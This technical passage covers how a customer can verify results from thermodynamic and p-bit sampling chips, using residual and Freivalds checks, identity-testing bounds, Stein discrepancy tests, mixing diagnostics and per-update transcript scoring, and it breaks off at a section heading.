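Sampling hardware can also do linear algebra. Aifer, Donatella and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra*, start from the system of equations Ax = b, where A is a d × d matrix and x is the unknown. They give a set of coupled oscillators the energy

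U(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx.

This requires A to be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero x. The Boltzmann distribution is then a Gaussian with mean A⁻¹b and, at temperature 1, covariance matrix A⁻¹. A Gaussian's mean is at its peak, where the energy is lowest and its gradient, Ax − b, is zero, so the mean solves the equations. *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) proposes using such solutions to train neural networks with methods that use the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

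To check a reported solution x̄, the verifier multiplies it by A and compares the result with b. This takes d² multiplications, while the usual direct methods of solving the equations take on the order of d³. Aifer and colleagues state the accuracy of their method as the relative residual, ‖Ax̄ − b‖/‖b‖, so a contract could set a limit on that residual.

Even when the residual is small, the relative error in x̄ can be as large as the relative residual times the condition number, which is the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If the condition number is 100, a relative residual of 0.1 per cent guarantees only that x̄ is within 10 per cent of the true solution. The limit on the residual can't be very strict, because the hardware's running time grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

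### Reading and checking a matrix inverse

With b set to zero, the oscillators fluctuate around zero and their covariance matrix gives the inverse of A. On Normal Computing's eight-cell machine, the user programs A into the capacitances, lets the circuit settle, and records the voltages. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere has an inverse with 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.67 elsewhere. Each of the two voltages should therefore have a variance of 1.33, and their product should average −0.67. To obtain the inverse, a computer only has to multiply pairs of readings and average the products.

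Suppose the operator returns a matrix B as the inverse of a d × d matrix A. The product AB should be the identity matrix I, but computing it in the ordinary way takes d³ multiplications, about as much work as inverting A. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check in 1977. The verifier picks a vector r whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes A(Br), and compares the result with r. If AB differs from I, the two vectors differ with a probability of at least one half, so the chance that twenty such tests all miss the error is less than one in a million. For d = 10,000, the twenty tests take about 4 × 10⁹ multiplications instead of 10¹². The verifier must choose the vectors after the operator has committed to B, because an operator who knew them could arrange the errors in B to cancel.

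An inverse estimated from noise is never exact, so the verifier needs to measure the size of the error. If AB = I + E, then ABr differs from r by Er. The entries of r are random signs, so products of different entries average to zero, and the average squared length of Er is the sum of the squared entries of E, which is the squared Frobenius norm ‖E‖². Both r and I have norm √d, so the root mean square of ‖ABr − r‖/‖r‖ over a few random vectors r estimates the relative error ‖E‖/‖I‖.

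Some faults can be recognised by the pattern of errors they produce. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that the strength of the injected noise sets the machine's effective temperature. The covariance is proportional to that temperature, so if the noise power is five per cent too high, every entry of B is five per cent too large and each test returns roughly 1.05r. The operator can fix this by dividing B by 1.05.

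Passing the test doesn't show that the inverse came from a thermodynamic machine. Kirsten, Selby and colleagues prove in *Theoretical analysis of thermodynamic matrix inversion* that, to a first approximation, the covariance approaches the inverse in the same way as the output of a deterministic algorithm that reduces the Frobenius norm of BA − I step by step. An operator could pass the test by running that algorithm on a GPU.

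Some results from this hardware can't be checked so quickly. Aifer and colleagues also estimate determinants, and a determinant is a single number, which the verifier can't check by multiplication. The operator could supply a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = A, which the verifier could test with random vectors before computing the determinant from L's diagonal. But an operator who had computed L could get the determinant the same way, without the chip.

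### How large an error to expect

The error of an ideal device is easy to calculate for an 8 × 8 matrix close to the identity, because the eight voltages are nearly independent and each has a variance of 1. After N independent samples, the mean squared error of each variance estimate is 2/N, and that of each covariance estimate is 1/N. The matrix has 8 diagonal and 56 off-diagonal entries, so the expected sum of squared errors is (8 × 2 + 56 × 1)/N = 72/N. The squared entries of the identity add up to 8. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 3/√N, which is 2.7 per cent for 12,000 samples. An ideal device's error would exceed 3.8 per cent less than once in a thousand runs.

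For a d × d matrix of this kind, the formula becomes √((d + 1)/N). With d = 10,000, the same 12,000 samples would give an error of 91 per cent, and reaching 2.7 per cent would take more than 13 million samples.

Melanson and colleagues inverted an 8 × 8 matrix on three copies of their board, taking 12,000 samples on each. The measured error levelled off above zero, whereas sampling error alone would have kept falling as the samples accumulated. *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion*, the group's shorter account of the experiment, also reports this remaining error. The group attributes it to imperfections such as components whose real values differ from their nominal ones.

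Their own measurements make this plausible. When they fitted a circuit model to the eight cells, the capacitances, nominally 6.5 nanofarads, came out between 6.14 and 6.77, with a root-mean-square error of 3.6 per cent. Uncorrected, an error of that size in a nearly diagonal matrix would keep the error of the inverse at about 3.6 per cent however long the machine ran, and would exceed the sampling error after about 7,000 independent samples. Some couplings were off by much more, with fitted values as low as half the nominal ones.

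The samples were probably not independent either. The board reads its voltages every 83 nanoseconds, while the group's formula gives a typical cell a correlation time of roughly 270 nanoseconds. If four readings carried as much information as one independent sample, the expected sampling error would double to 5.5 per cent. The group also used the machine for the inversion in a line-fitting problem, and the result is consistent with an error of several per cent. The fitted line had an intercept of 2.26 and a slope of 0.49, against 2.24 and 0.52 from a digital computer, so the slope was about six per cent too low.

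The verifier doesn't need to separate these causes, because multiplying back measures the total error. This check also works when the operator has changed the sampling procedure to improve the answer. *Error Mitigation for Thermodynamic Computing* (Aifer, Melanson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for hardware that can be set only to certain values. If the target variance is 1.5 and the device can produce only 1 or 2, the method chooses between the two settings at random for each sample, so that the pooled samples have a variance of 1.5. With four random settings of the whole matrix, this cut the final error of an 8 × 8 inversion by about 20 per cent. The pooled samples no longer follow a Gaussian, because they mix Gaussians of different widths. A test of the distribution could therefore reject samples that give a better inverse.

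### Neural networks computed from averages

In Z1T, Extropic applies the same idea to language models. A p-bit whose neighbours stay fixed has an average value of

tanh(b + Σⱼ Jⱼsⱼ),

where b is its bias and tanh is an S-shaped function that neural networks commonly use. The p-bit in the first worked example, whose bias and neighbours add up to 0.6, averages tanh(0.6) = 0.54. One p-bit thus does the work of one artificial neuron. Each input number takes up four p-bits, with weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the Z1's 16 connections per p-bit allow four inputs to each neuron.

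A verifier can calculate tanh(0.6) on an ordinary computer and compare it with the chip's average. The average of N independent samples has a standard error of √((1 − m²)/N), where m is the true mean. Extropic's speed estimate assumes 32 samples per layer, which gives a standard error of 0.15 in this example, so a chip that ran the computation correctly could easily give an average of 0.4 or 0.7.

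That is a weak check on one neuron, but the verifier can detect errors that all go in the same direction by combining many neurons. The Z1T model in Extropic's estimates is 512 values wide. If 512 independent neurons all averaged 0.05 too high, their mean discrepancy would be more than six standard errors from zero. Checking individual values precisely would require far more sampling. Extropic estimates 16 microseconds of sampling per token, the unit of text the model produces at each step, for 25 layers run one after another. Taking the 65,536 samples needed for eight-bit precision would raise this to 33 milliseconds unless many copies ran in parallel.

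The digital reference must also perform the same calculation as the chip. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 1 and a single input p-bit, with a coupling of 2, that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. If the chip averages the input to zero before passing it to the neuron, the output is tanh(1) = 0.76. If it passes the changing input straight to the neuron, the output is the average of tanh(3) and tanh(−1), which is 0.12. Taking more samples won't close that gap, so the operator has to declare where the averaging happens. The verifier should start each layer from that layer's recorded inputs so that earlier sampling errors don't build up in the comparison.

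A verifier can check the rest of the model by ordinary replay. In Extropic's projections, the Z1 uses 8.74 of the 294.52 nanojoules spent on each token, and an FPGA uses the remainder. This total leaves out the final layer, which scores every possible next token. Running that layer on the FPGA as well would bring the total to about 136 microjoules. Given the recorded samples, a verifier could therefore exactly replay the computations that use most of the energy. But the Z1 then draws the next token at random from the final layer's scores, so there is no correct value to compare that token with.

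### Correcting samples digitally

Besides importance weighting, software can use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to turn draws from a simpler distribution q into samples from the wanted distribution π. Verdon and colleagues ran this too with a calibrated p-bit on X0, and the results were consistent with those from software randomness. The algorithm keeps a current state x. The chip proposes a new state x′ drawn from q, and the software accepts it with probability

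a = min(1, π(x′)q(x) / (π(x)q(x′))).

If it rejects the proposal, it repeats x as the next sample. The normalising constant of π cancels again. Over a long run the samples follow π, even if q approximates π poorly.

This assumes that the chip really draws from q. Suppose the chip draws from q′ while the software still uses q in the formula. Write w(x) = π(x)/q(x), so that the acceptance probability is min(1, w(x′)/w(x)), and consider a distribution proportional to q′(x)w(x). Under it, moves from x to x′ happen at a rate proportional to

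q′(x)w(x) · q′(x′) · min(1, w(x′)/w(x)) = q′(x)q′(x′) · min(w(x), w(x′)).

The right-hand side stays the same when x and x′ are swapped, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution doesn't change. The sampler therefore converges to π(x)q′(x)/q(x), normalised, instead of π(x). Importance weighting converges to the same distribution, because it gives weight π/q to samples that appear with frequency q′.

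If eight p-bits are programmed to output 1 with probability 0.5 but actually do so with probability 0.55, the ratio of actual to programmed probability, q′/q, is 1.1ᵏ × 0.9⁸⁻ᵏ for a state with k ones. It ranges from 0.43 for all zeros to 2.14 for all ones. If the target distribution π puts half its probability on each of those two states, as a strongly coupled ring nearly does, the corrected samples will be all ones 83 per cent of the time instead of 50. The effect is the same as adding a bias of 0.1 to every spin in the target model. Replaying the log won't detect this error, which remains however many samples are drawn.

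The operator could put measured probabilities into the formula instead of programmed ones, but the result would then depend on how accurate those measurements were. The software can avoid most of this problem with a different kind of proposal, in which the chip's eight bits determine which spins of the current state to flip. If those bits don't depend on the current state or on earlier draws, going from x to x′ is exactly as likely as going back, because both moves flip the same spins. q therefore cancels, and the formula reduces to min(1, π(x′)/π(x)). P-bits that output 1 with probability 0.55 then change how fast the sampler mixes but not the distribution it approaches. However, successive samples resemble one another more closely, and a verifier still has to establish that the draws are independent.

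When the samples themselves are the product, the verifier has to test their distribution. Melanson and colleagues distinguish matrix inversion from jobs of this kind, such as drawing Gaussian samples for a simulation. Image generation and next-token selection in Z1T are also jobs of this kind. Checking that each output scores well isn't enough, because an operator could pass every energy check by always returning the lowest-energy state. A customer who ordered a thousand different pictures would then get a thousand identical ones.

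## Testing output samples against the declared distribution

A verifier can treat the chip as a closed box and test whether its samples fit the declared distribution. This is called goodness-of-fit testing in statistics and identity testing in computer science, where researchers have worked out how many samples it takes.

### How many samples a test needs

*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines identity testing for a verifier who has a full description of the declared distribution P and draws independent samples from an unknown distribution Q. The test must accept with probability at least 2/3 if Q equals P, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if Q is at a distance of ε or more from P. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because taking the majority verdict of 51 repetitions raises it above 99 per cent. If Q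 differs from P by a distance less than ε, the test may give either answer, so honest hardware that is slightly inaccurate needs a more tolerant test.

For a distribution over N states, the general bound is on the order of √N/ε² samples, with ε measured as total variation distance. Leaving out the constant factor, a test with ε = 0.05 needs these numbers:

| P-bits | Samples | Time at 50 million samples per second |
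|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,400 | 0.13 milliseconds |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 minutes |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 285 years |
| 269,568 (a full Z1) | a number with more than 40,000 digits | out of reach |

The times assume a fresh independent sample on every clock tick. If each sample takes 250 sweeps, the 285 years become about 71,000.

The square root has the same origin as the birthday paradox. Suppose an operator declares eight independent fair p-bits, so that all 256 states are equally likely. The verifier draws 6,400 samples and counts the pairs that match. There are about 20 million pairs, and each matches with probability 1/256, so the verifier expects about 80,000 matches, with a standard deviation of about 280. If Q is at distance ε = 0.05 from uniform, some states come up too often, which raises the chance of a match by a factor of at least 1 + 4ε², or 1 per cent. That adds at least about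 800 matches, nearly three standard deviations, which is enough to notice.

With far fewer than √N samples, there are hardly any matches to count, and some errors can't be detected. For example, suppose the N states are grouped into pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which state becomes 10 per cent more likely and which 10 per cent less. The resulting distribution is 0.05 away from uniform. But a verifier who doesn't know the coin tosses and has drawn at most one sample from each pair can't distinguish this distribution from the uniform one, because either member of each pair was equally likely to turn up. More computing power doesn't help, since the samples don't contain the information.

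### Why flat distributions are the hard ones

The same problem affects any distribution that spreads its probability thinly. In *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018) studied quantum samplers, machines designed to draw from distributions that ordinary computers can't sample efficiently. They showed that even if a verifier has unlimited computing power and the declared probability of every output, the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as 1/√p₀, where p₀ is the probability of the most likely output. If p₀ is tiny, the distribution is flat and samples almost never repeat.

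The usual proofs that quantum samplers are hard to imitate rely on a property that also makes their output distributions flat. The machines best suited to demonstrating a quantum advantage are therefore ones that nobody can verify from samples alone. Flatness prevents this verification even when the computation is easy. Hangleiter and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution over exponentially many outputs, which a laptop can sample, is just as impossible to verify in this way.

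Some p-bit programs have distributions that aren't flat. The four-p-bit ring with couplings of 2 spends almost all its time in two states, so p₀ is about 0.5 and the bound doesn't rule out a practical test. But suppose that on a full Z1, no p-bit ever took either value with a probability above 0.99, whatever its neighbours' values. Even if every p-bit were almost fully predictable, the chip's most likely state would have a probability of at most 0.99 to the power 269,568, which is below 10⁻¹¹⁷⁶. The test would need on the order of 10⁵⁸⁸ samples.

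A verifier can still test part of the output. Any eight of the Z1's p-bits have only 256 joint states, so about 6,400 readouts are enough to check those p-bits against their declared joint distribution, if the verifier can compute it. Hangleiter and colleagues accept such coarse tests as useful evidence against plausible faults, but the tests don't rule out a distribution that is correct for the chosen p-bits and wrong elsewhere.

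### The boson-sampling dispute

In 2013, two groups of physicists and computer scientists disagreed about how much a verifier of boson sampling may use its knowledge of the declared distribution. In boson sampling, a machine sends n identical photons through a network of beam splitters, described by a matrix A, and records where they come out. The probability of an outcome with at most one photon per exit is the squared magnitude of the permanent of the corresponding part of A. The permanent is like the determinant without the minus signs, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it.

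In *Boson-Sampling in the light of sample complexity* (2013), Gogolin, Kliesch and colleagues claimed that a verifier couldn't realistically tell a perfect boson sampler from a source of uniform noise. They proved that any symmetric test, which counts how often outcomes repeat but ignores which outcomes they are, needs at least on the order of e^(n/2) samples to do so. They considered only symmetric tests because, they argued, the verifier can't compute the outcomes' probabilities and so gains no information from their labels. Someone could therefore pass off uniform noise from a laptop as a boson sampler's output with little risk of discovery.

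*BosonSampling Is Far From Uniform* (Aaronson and Arkhipov, 2013) accepts the proof but rejects the restriction. The verifier knows A, because A is the input to the problem, and has no reason to ignore it. If the verifier uses the labels, a constant number of samples is enough in principle to distinguish boson samples from uniform noise, because for almost every A the distribution is at a constant distance from uniform, however many photons there are. The paper also gives a fast test that never computes a permanent. For each outcome, the test multiplies the squared lengths of the corresponding rows of A and checks whether the suitably scaled product is at least 1. Real boson samples pass more often than uniform noise does, by at least 11 percentage points. With 30 photons, the verifier could even compute the permanents, at about 64 billion operations each.

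Aaronson and Arkhipov were right about the laptop, because a verifier has no reason to discard the labels. But their fast test only rules out uniform noise. They show that simple classical imitations produce the same statistics, and they report Fernando Brandão's observation that for any fixed polynomial limit on a test's size, some efficiently sampled imitation will pass every test within the limit. Gogolin and two of his three coauthors later supported their broader pessimism by proving, with Hangleiter, the bound for flat distributions, which holds even when the verifier knows every probability. The verifier needs exponentially many samples to distinguish the declared distribution from every distant alternative, though only a few to distinguish it from one known alternative.

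For p-bits, the labels are even more useful, because a verifier can compute the ratio of two states' probabilities with a few additions. In the earlier example of 269,568 supposedly fair p-bits that were each off by 0.01, counting the ones in a single readout was enough to detect the error. A symmetric test would provide no information there, because no readout would ever repeat.

### Assuming that the chip is some Ising model

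To use fewer samples than the general bound requires, the verifier has to exclude some distributions in advance. *Testing Ising Models* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Kamath, 2016) assumes that the hidden distribution is an Ising model, like the declared one, but with unknown biases and couplings. The number of samples needed then grows only as a power of the number of spins.

The reason becomes clear when one adds the KL divergences in both directions. The normalising constants cancel, and the sum is

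Σᵢ (hᵢ − h′ᵢ)(⟨sᵢ⟩ − ⟨sᵢ⟩′) + Σ (Jᵢⱼ − J′ᵢⱼ)(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩′),

where angle brackets stand for averages and primes mark the hidden model. If the sum is large, at least one of its terms must be large too. So either some p-bit has the wrong average or some pair has the wrong correlation, and the verifier only has to check averages and pairs.

For models without biases, with couplings of at most β and at most d neighbours per spin, the test by Daskalakis and colleagues needs on the order of n²d²β²/ε² samples, where ε is now the two-way KL divergence. A total variation distance of 0.05 guarantees a two-way divergence of at least 0.01, so ε can be set to 0.01. With 16 neighbours and couplings up to 0.5, 100 p-bits then need 6.4 × 10⁹ samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. At 50 million samples per second that takes about two minutes instead of 285 years. The number of samples grows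 only polynomially, but it is still impractical for a full Z1, which needs 4.6 × 10¹⁶. Collecting them would take 30 years at the same rate and more than 7,000 years at 200,000 samples per second.

Further assumptions can make even the full chip testable. If there are no biases and the hidden couplings are all positive and weak, checking that the spins are independent takes only about n/ε samples. That is 27 million for a Z1, or a little over two minutes at 200,000 samples per second.

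All this depends on the hidden distribution being an Ising model. Suppose an operator declares three independent fair p-bits, but the third outputs 1 exactly when the first two differ. Each p-bit still averages one half and each pair is independent, but only four of the eight states ever occur, and the total variation distance is 0.5. An Ising model can't produce this distribution, because its energy contains only terms for single spins and pairs, but a faulty chip might. A chip that stops before it has mixed needn't follow an Ising model either. Blanca and colleagues likewise object that a noisy version of the declared distribution may not belong to any convenient class. They assume nothing about the noisy distribution and instead let the verifier redraw one variable with all the others fixed, which requires more access than a closed box gives.

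### The limit for strongly coupled networks

A verifier who checks correlations must also know the correlations that the declared distribution implies. Daskalakis and colleagues assume these are known, as Bezáková, Blanca and colleagues (2019) note in *Lower bounds for testing graphical models*. An ordinary computer can estimate the correlations efficiently if all couplings are positive and all biases push the same way. If some couplings are positive and others negative, there may be no efficient method, and testing is then hard however many samples the chip supplies.

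*Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the kind of network that the Z1 implements, with positive and negative couplings on a two-colourable graph. Again let β be the largest coupling and d the largest number of neighbours. If βd grows faster than log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can test all such models unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for max-cut and many other hard problems, which almost no one expects. The theorem holds even if there are no biases, every p-bit is visible, and the test only has to reject distributions at nearly the maximum distance of 1 from the declared one. If βd grows no faster than log n, an efficient test can learn the unknown couplings from the samples and compare them with the declared ones.

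This condition cannot be applied to the Z1 alone, because the theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger networks. With couplings up to 0.5, the Z1's βd is 8 and the natural logarithm of 269,568 is 12.5, but "grows faster than" has no meaning for a single pair of numbers. The favourable half is no more informative for one chip, because the learning method's sample count grows as e^(cβd) for some constant c. With βd = 8, the exponential factor is about 3,000 if c is 1 and 79 trillion if c is 4.

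The theorem also concerns the worst case. No fast algorithm works for every network in the class, but one may work for every network that customers run. The proof uses random links in its hard examples, whereas the Z1 connects each p-bit only to nearby ones.

Anyone who can sample efficiently from the declared distribution can also efficiently test the chip's samples against it. If the Z1 gets close to the Boltzmann distribution in 250 sweeps, an ordinary computer can run the same 250 sweeps with pseudorandom numbers. One sweep takes about 4.3 million additions, so one sample takes about a billion. The verifier can collect such samples, estimate the correlations and compare them with the chip's. The families of networks in the theorem must therefore be ones that the chip couldn't sample in a reasonable number of sweeps either. For other networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation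 the simulation takes.

### Discarded p-bits

Operators often read out only part of the chip. In many Boltzmann machines some of the p-bits, the hidden variables, serve only to create dependencies among the others. Suppose three visible p-bits are each connected, with coupling J, to one hidden p-bit with bias h. Summing over the hidden p-bit's two values adds

−ln(2 cosh(h + J(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)))

to the energy of the visible ones. Unless h or J is zero, this expression contains a three-way interaction, so the visible p-bits no longer form an Ising model and checking pairs isn't enough.

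According to Blanca and colleagues, no polynomial-time algorithm can test general models with hidden variables unless RP = NP. Learning the model first is also slow. For a network with one visible and one hidden layer, they cite a method whose running time grows as n^(d+1), where n is the number of visible variables and d is the largest number of connections to a hidden variable. If an operator hid all the white p-bits of a Z1 and read out the 134,784 black ones, this method would take about 10⁸⁷ operations.

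Hiding a single colour interferes less with tests that need only ratios of probabilities. White p-bits aren't connected to each other, so each contributes a separate term of the kind above, and the verifier can add them up. If the hidden p-bits include connected ones, the sum no longer splits into one term per p-bit. The simplest remedy is to read out the hidden p-bits too during a test, which uses extra readout energy.

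### Tests that avoid the normalising constant

No feasible test can catch every error, so practical tests target the likely ones. Aaronson and Arkhipov suggest computing the declared probability of each sample and checking whether the histogram of these probabilities has the right shape. For p-bits, a histogram of the samples' energies serves the same purpose and doesn't require computing the partition function Z.

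In the ring with couplings of 0.5, the energies −2, 0 and +2 should occur 54.6, 44.4 and 1.0 per cent of the time. If the couplings were effectively five per cent too weak, the average energy would rise from −1.07 to −1.02, and the verifier would need about 3,300 independent samples to detect the shift at three standard errors. Each readout of a large chip averages over many more couplings, so the verifier usually needs far fewer readouts, but it needs a simulation to find the expected histogram.

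The energy histogram can't detect errors that exchange states of equal energy. If the chip returned the all-up state every time it should have returned the all-down state, the histogram would still be correct, but the distribution would be off by 0.273. Averages easily detect this fault, because every spin would average 0.55 instead of 0. But averages and pair correlations can't detect the three-p-bit fault described above, because every single p-bit and every pair has the correct statistics.

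The kernel Stein discrepancy combines many comparisons into one number. It builds on a method developed by the statistician Charles Stein, and *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier turns a function f into a new function whose average under the declared distribution is zero. If the new function's average over the chip's samples is clearly nonzero, the samples come from a different distribution.

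Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions via Stein Discrepancy*, adapted the method to discrete variables such as spins. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the state x with spin i flipped, and

rᵢ(x) = P(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/P(x) = exp(−2xᵢ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)).

Z cancels in the ratio rᵢ(x) = P(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/P(x). The average of f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − rᵢ(x)f(x) under P is zero for any function f. Multiplying both terms by P(x) gives P(x)f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) and P(x⁽ⁱ⁾)f(x). Exchanging x and x⁽ⁱ⁾ turns one into the other, so their sums over all states are equal.

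Suppose a single p-bit should output 1 with probability 0.7, and f is 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0. Each 1 then scores −0.3/0.7 ≈ −0.43 and each 0 scores 1. If the p-bit works as declared, the average score is 0.7 × (−0.3/0.7) + 0.3 × 1 = 0. If it instead outputs 1 with probability 0.6, the average is about 0.14.

One function can miss an error on a larger chip, so the discrepancy is the largest average over a whole family of functions. A kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two states are, defines the family in such a way that the maximum has a formula. The squared discrepancy is the average, over pairs of independent samples x and y, of

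κ(x, y) = Σᵢ [k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾) − rᵢ(x)k(x, y⁽ⁱ⁾) − rᵢ(y)k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y) + rᵢ(x)rᵢ(y)k(x, y)].

Yang and colleagues use the kernel e^(−H), where H is the fraction of spins in which x and y differ. For the single p-bit, the discrepancy is then 0 if the probability is 0.7 as declared and 0.096 if it is 0.6. With a kernel of this kind, the true discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are equal, but an estimate from finitely many samples varies by chance. To measure this variation, the verifier randomly reweights the samples thousands of times. It rejects if the original estimate exceeds 95 per cent of the reweighted estimates.

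They tried the test on a simulated 10 × 10 lattice of 100 spins. In one experiment the declared couplings were all 0.2 and the samples came from a lattice with couplings of 0.167. They used up to about 1,000 samples, each from its own run of 100,000 steps. The test rejected correct samples at most about five per cent of the time, as intended. In most cases it detected wrong distributions more often than a common test that compares the samples with a second set drawn from the declared model.

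A thousand samples is far fewer than the 4.5 × 10¹⁷ that the general bound gives for 100 p-bits. The two figures are consistent because an error in every coupling changes every correlation in the lattice, whereas the bound also covers errors spread so thinly that the discrepancy is far too small to measure.

### A missing mode

Because rᵢ compares a state only with its immediate neighbours, the Stein test is good at finding local errors. It can fail badly if the samples are locally right but come from only some of the distribution's modes (high-probability regions).

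Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) show in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* that a test of this kind can fail to detect that half the declared distribution is missing from the samples. Their declared distribution has two equal Gaussian peaks, and all 1,000 of their samples come from the left one. When the peaks are six or more standard deviations apart, the test rejects these samples only about five per cent of the time, no more often than it rejects correct ones. They also prove that the number of samples needed to detect the missing peak grows at least as fast as e^(Δ²/64), where Δ is the separation between the peaks.

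The same thing happens on the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 2. If the chip never leaves the valley around the all-up state, its output distribution is at a distance of about 0.5 from the declared one. But the ratios between neighbouring states within that valley are all correct. They are wrong only where the chip should cross to the other valley, and the 12 states in between have a total probability of only 0.002. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes the corresponding weakness in a method for fitting models. If few samples fall between two separate regions, there is too little evidence to determine their relative weights.

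In an experiment with isolated peaks, *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) found that one common kernel still detected an under-sampled peak at settings where another didn't. Liu, Duncan and Gandy's remedy is to move each sample by random jumps between the peaks before testing, with an acceptance rule that leaves the declared distribution unchanged. Correct samples therefore still pass, while wrong proportions turn into local distortions that the Stein test can detect. In the two-peak example, this raised the detection rate from about 5 per cent to almost 100 per cent. But the method has to locate the peaks first, so it offers little protection against a missing peak that the verifier doesn't know about.

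The verifier needs none of this on the ring, because symmetry requires the two valleys to be equally likely and a simple average shows that the samples favour one. A model trained on dogs and aeroplanes has no such symmetry. To know how often each should appear, the verifier would need a simulation that crosses between the valleys often enough to measure their proportions, which may take as long as it would on the chip.

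### Whether the chip has mixed

A missing mode usually means that the chip hasn't run long enough to mix. People who run such samplers in software check for this with convergence diagnostics, such as starting several runs in different states and comparing their results. On the strongly coupled ring, ten runs of ten sweeps started from the all-down state will nearly all end there, with no sign of a second mode. A run started from the all-up state reveals the problem, but on a large chip the verifier may not know which starting states to try.

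Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, prove that this difficulty affects every possible diagnostic. They give the diagnostic the complete update rule and a time t. It only has to distinguish a process that has come reasonably close to its long-run distribution by time t from one that is still far away at some multiple of t. How hard this is depends on what else the diagnostic knows:

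- If it knows the starting state and a guaranteed upper limit on the mixing time, the problem is hard for the class SZK. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether two given sampling programs have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones, and researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in general.
- If the process must mix from every starting state, the problem is coNP-hard even with the upper limit. It is then at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.
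- Without the upper limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

As with the testing theorems, these are worst-case results. They cover any update rule that a digital circuit can compute, and a particular Ising model on a grid may be much easier. If the couplings are weak, one can prove that the chip mixes. Flipping one neighbour changes the probability of a p-bit's outcome by at most tanh|J|. Let α be the largest sum of these bounds over the neighbours of any one p-bit. If α is below 1, differences between two runs die out whatever their starting states. Roland Dobrushin introduced conditions of this kind. Each colour update multiplies the largest remaining chance of a disagreement by at most α, so after K sweeps the total variation distance from the Boltzmann distribution is at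 most nα^(2K−1).

The ring meets the condition with couplings of 0.5 (α = 0.92) but not with couplings of 2 (α = 1.93). On a Z1, where each p-bit has 16 neighbours, couplings of at most 0.05 give α = 0.80, and 39 sweeps guarantee a distance below 0.01, whatever the starting state. The condition fails if every coupling is above about 0.063. The chip may still mix quickly in that case, but this argument no longer proves that it does.

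An operator who can't prove that the chain has mixed can instead declare the distribution it reaches after K sweeps. The energy and Stein tests don't apply to that distribution, so the verifier has to use simulation or check the individual updates.

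## Testing single updates and clamped parts of the chip

Verification is much easier when the verifier can look inside the chip, because each p-bit updates by a simple, known rule that depends on its neighbours. The verifier can test the updates against that rule using a transcript, which here means a record of the chip's state after every sweep.

Testing single updates also works for declarations that the energy and Stein tests can't handle. If the starting state is right and every update follows the rule, the state after K sweeps has the declared K-sweep distribution, whether or not the chip has mixed. The couplings can be strong, or differ in the two directions, and the verifier doesn't need the normalising constant.

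### Scoring a p-bit's updates

Suppose a p-bit's neighbours imply probabilities of 0.77, 0.31 and 0.50 for a 1 in three successive updates, and the outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. Subtracting each probability from its outcome gives 0.23, −0.31 and 0.50, which add up to 0.42. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the three variances add up to 0.64 and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.80. The test statistic is the ratio of the two:

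T = Σₜ (xₜ − pₜ) / √(Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ)),

where xₜ is the outcome of update t and pₜ its predicted probability. Here T is 0.52, which is unremarkable. Over a long transcript, a correct p-bit gives a T that follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each outcome influences later probabilities through the neighbours, but this doesn't spoil the calculation. Since pₜ takes account of everything that happened before update t, each difference averages zero whatever came earlier.

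Suppose a p-bit should output 1 about half the time, but its probability of doing so is 0.05 too high. After n updates the differences add up to about 0.05n, with a standard deviation of 0.5√n, so T is about 0.1√n. T reaches five standard deviations after 2,500 updates. Every p-bit updates once per sweep, so 2,500 sweeps give every p-bit on the Z1 enough updates. At one bit per p-bit per sweep, the transcript takes up 84 megabytes, and a laptop can recompute its probabilities in seconds.

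The verifier needs a threshold as high as five standard deviations because it is testing 269,568 p-bits at once. On a perfect chip, about 730 of them would fail by chance with a threshold of three, whereas with a threshold of five the chance that even one fails is about 14 per cent. After 2,500 updates, a p-bit with an error of exactly 0.05 has an even chance of failing the test. Catching nine in ten such p-bits takes about 4,000 updates.

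T can miss a wrong coupling. Suppose a coupling of 0.5 is really 0.45. If a p-bit's probability of being 1 is near 0.5, the error lowers that probability by 0.025 when the neighbour is +1 and raises it by 0.025 when the neighbour is −1. These errors cancel if the neighbour takes both values equally often. Multiplying each difference by the neighbour's value before adding makes them accumulate instead. Detecting this coupling error at five standard deviations then takes 10,000 updates.

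### What a transcript costs

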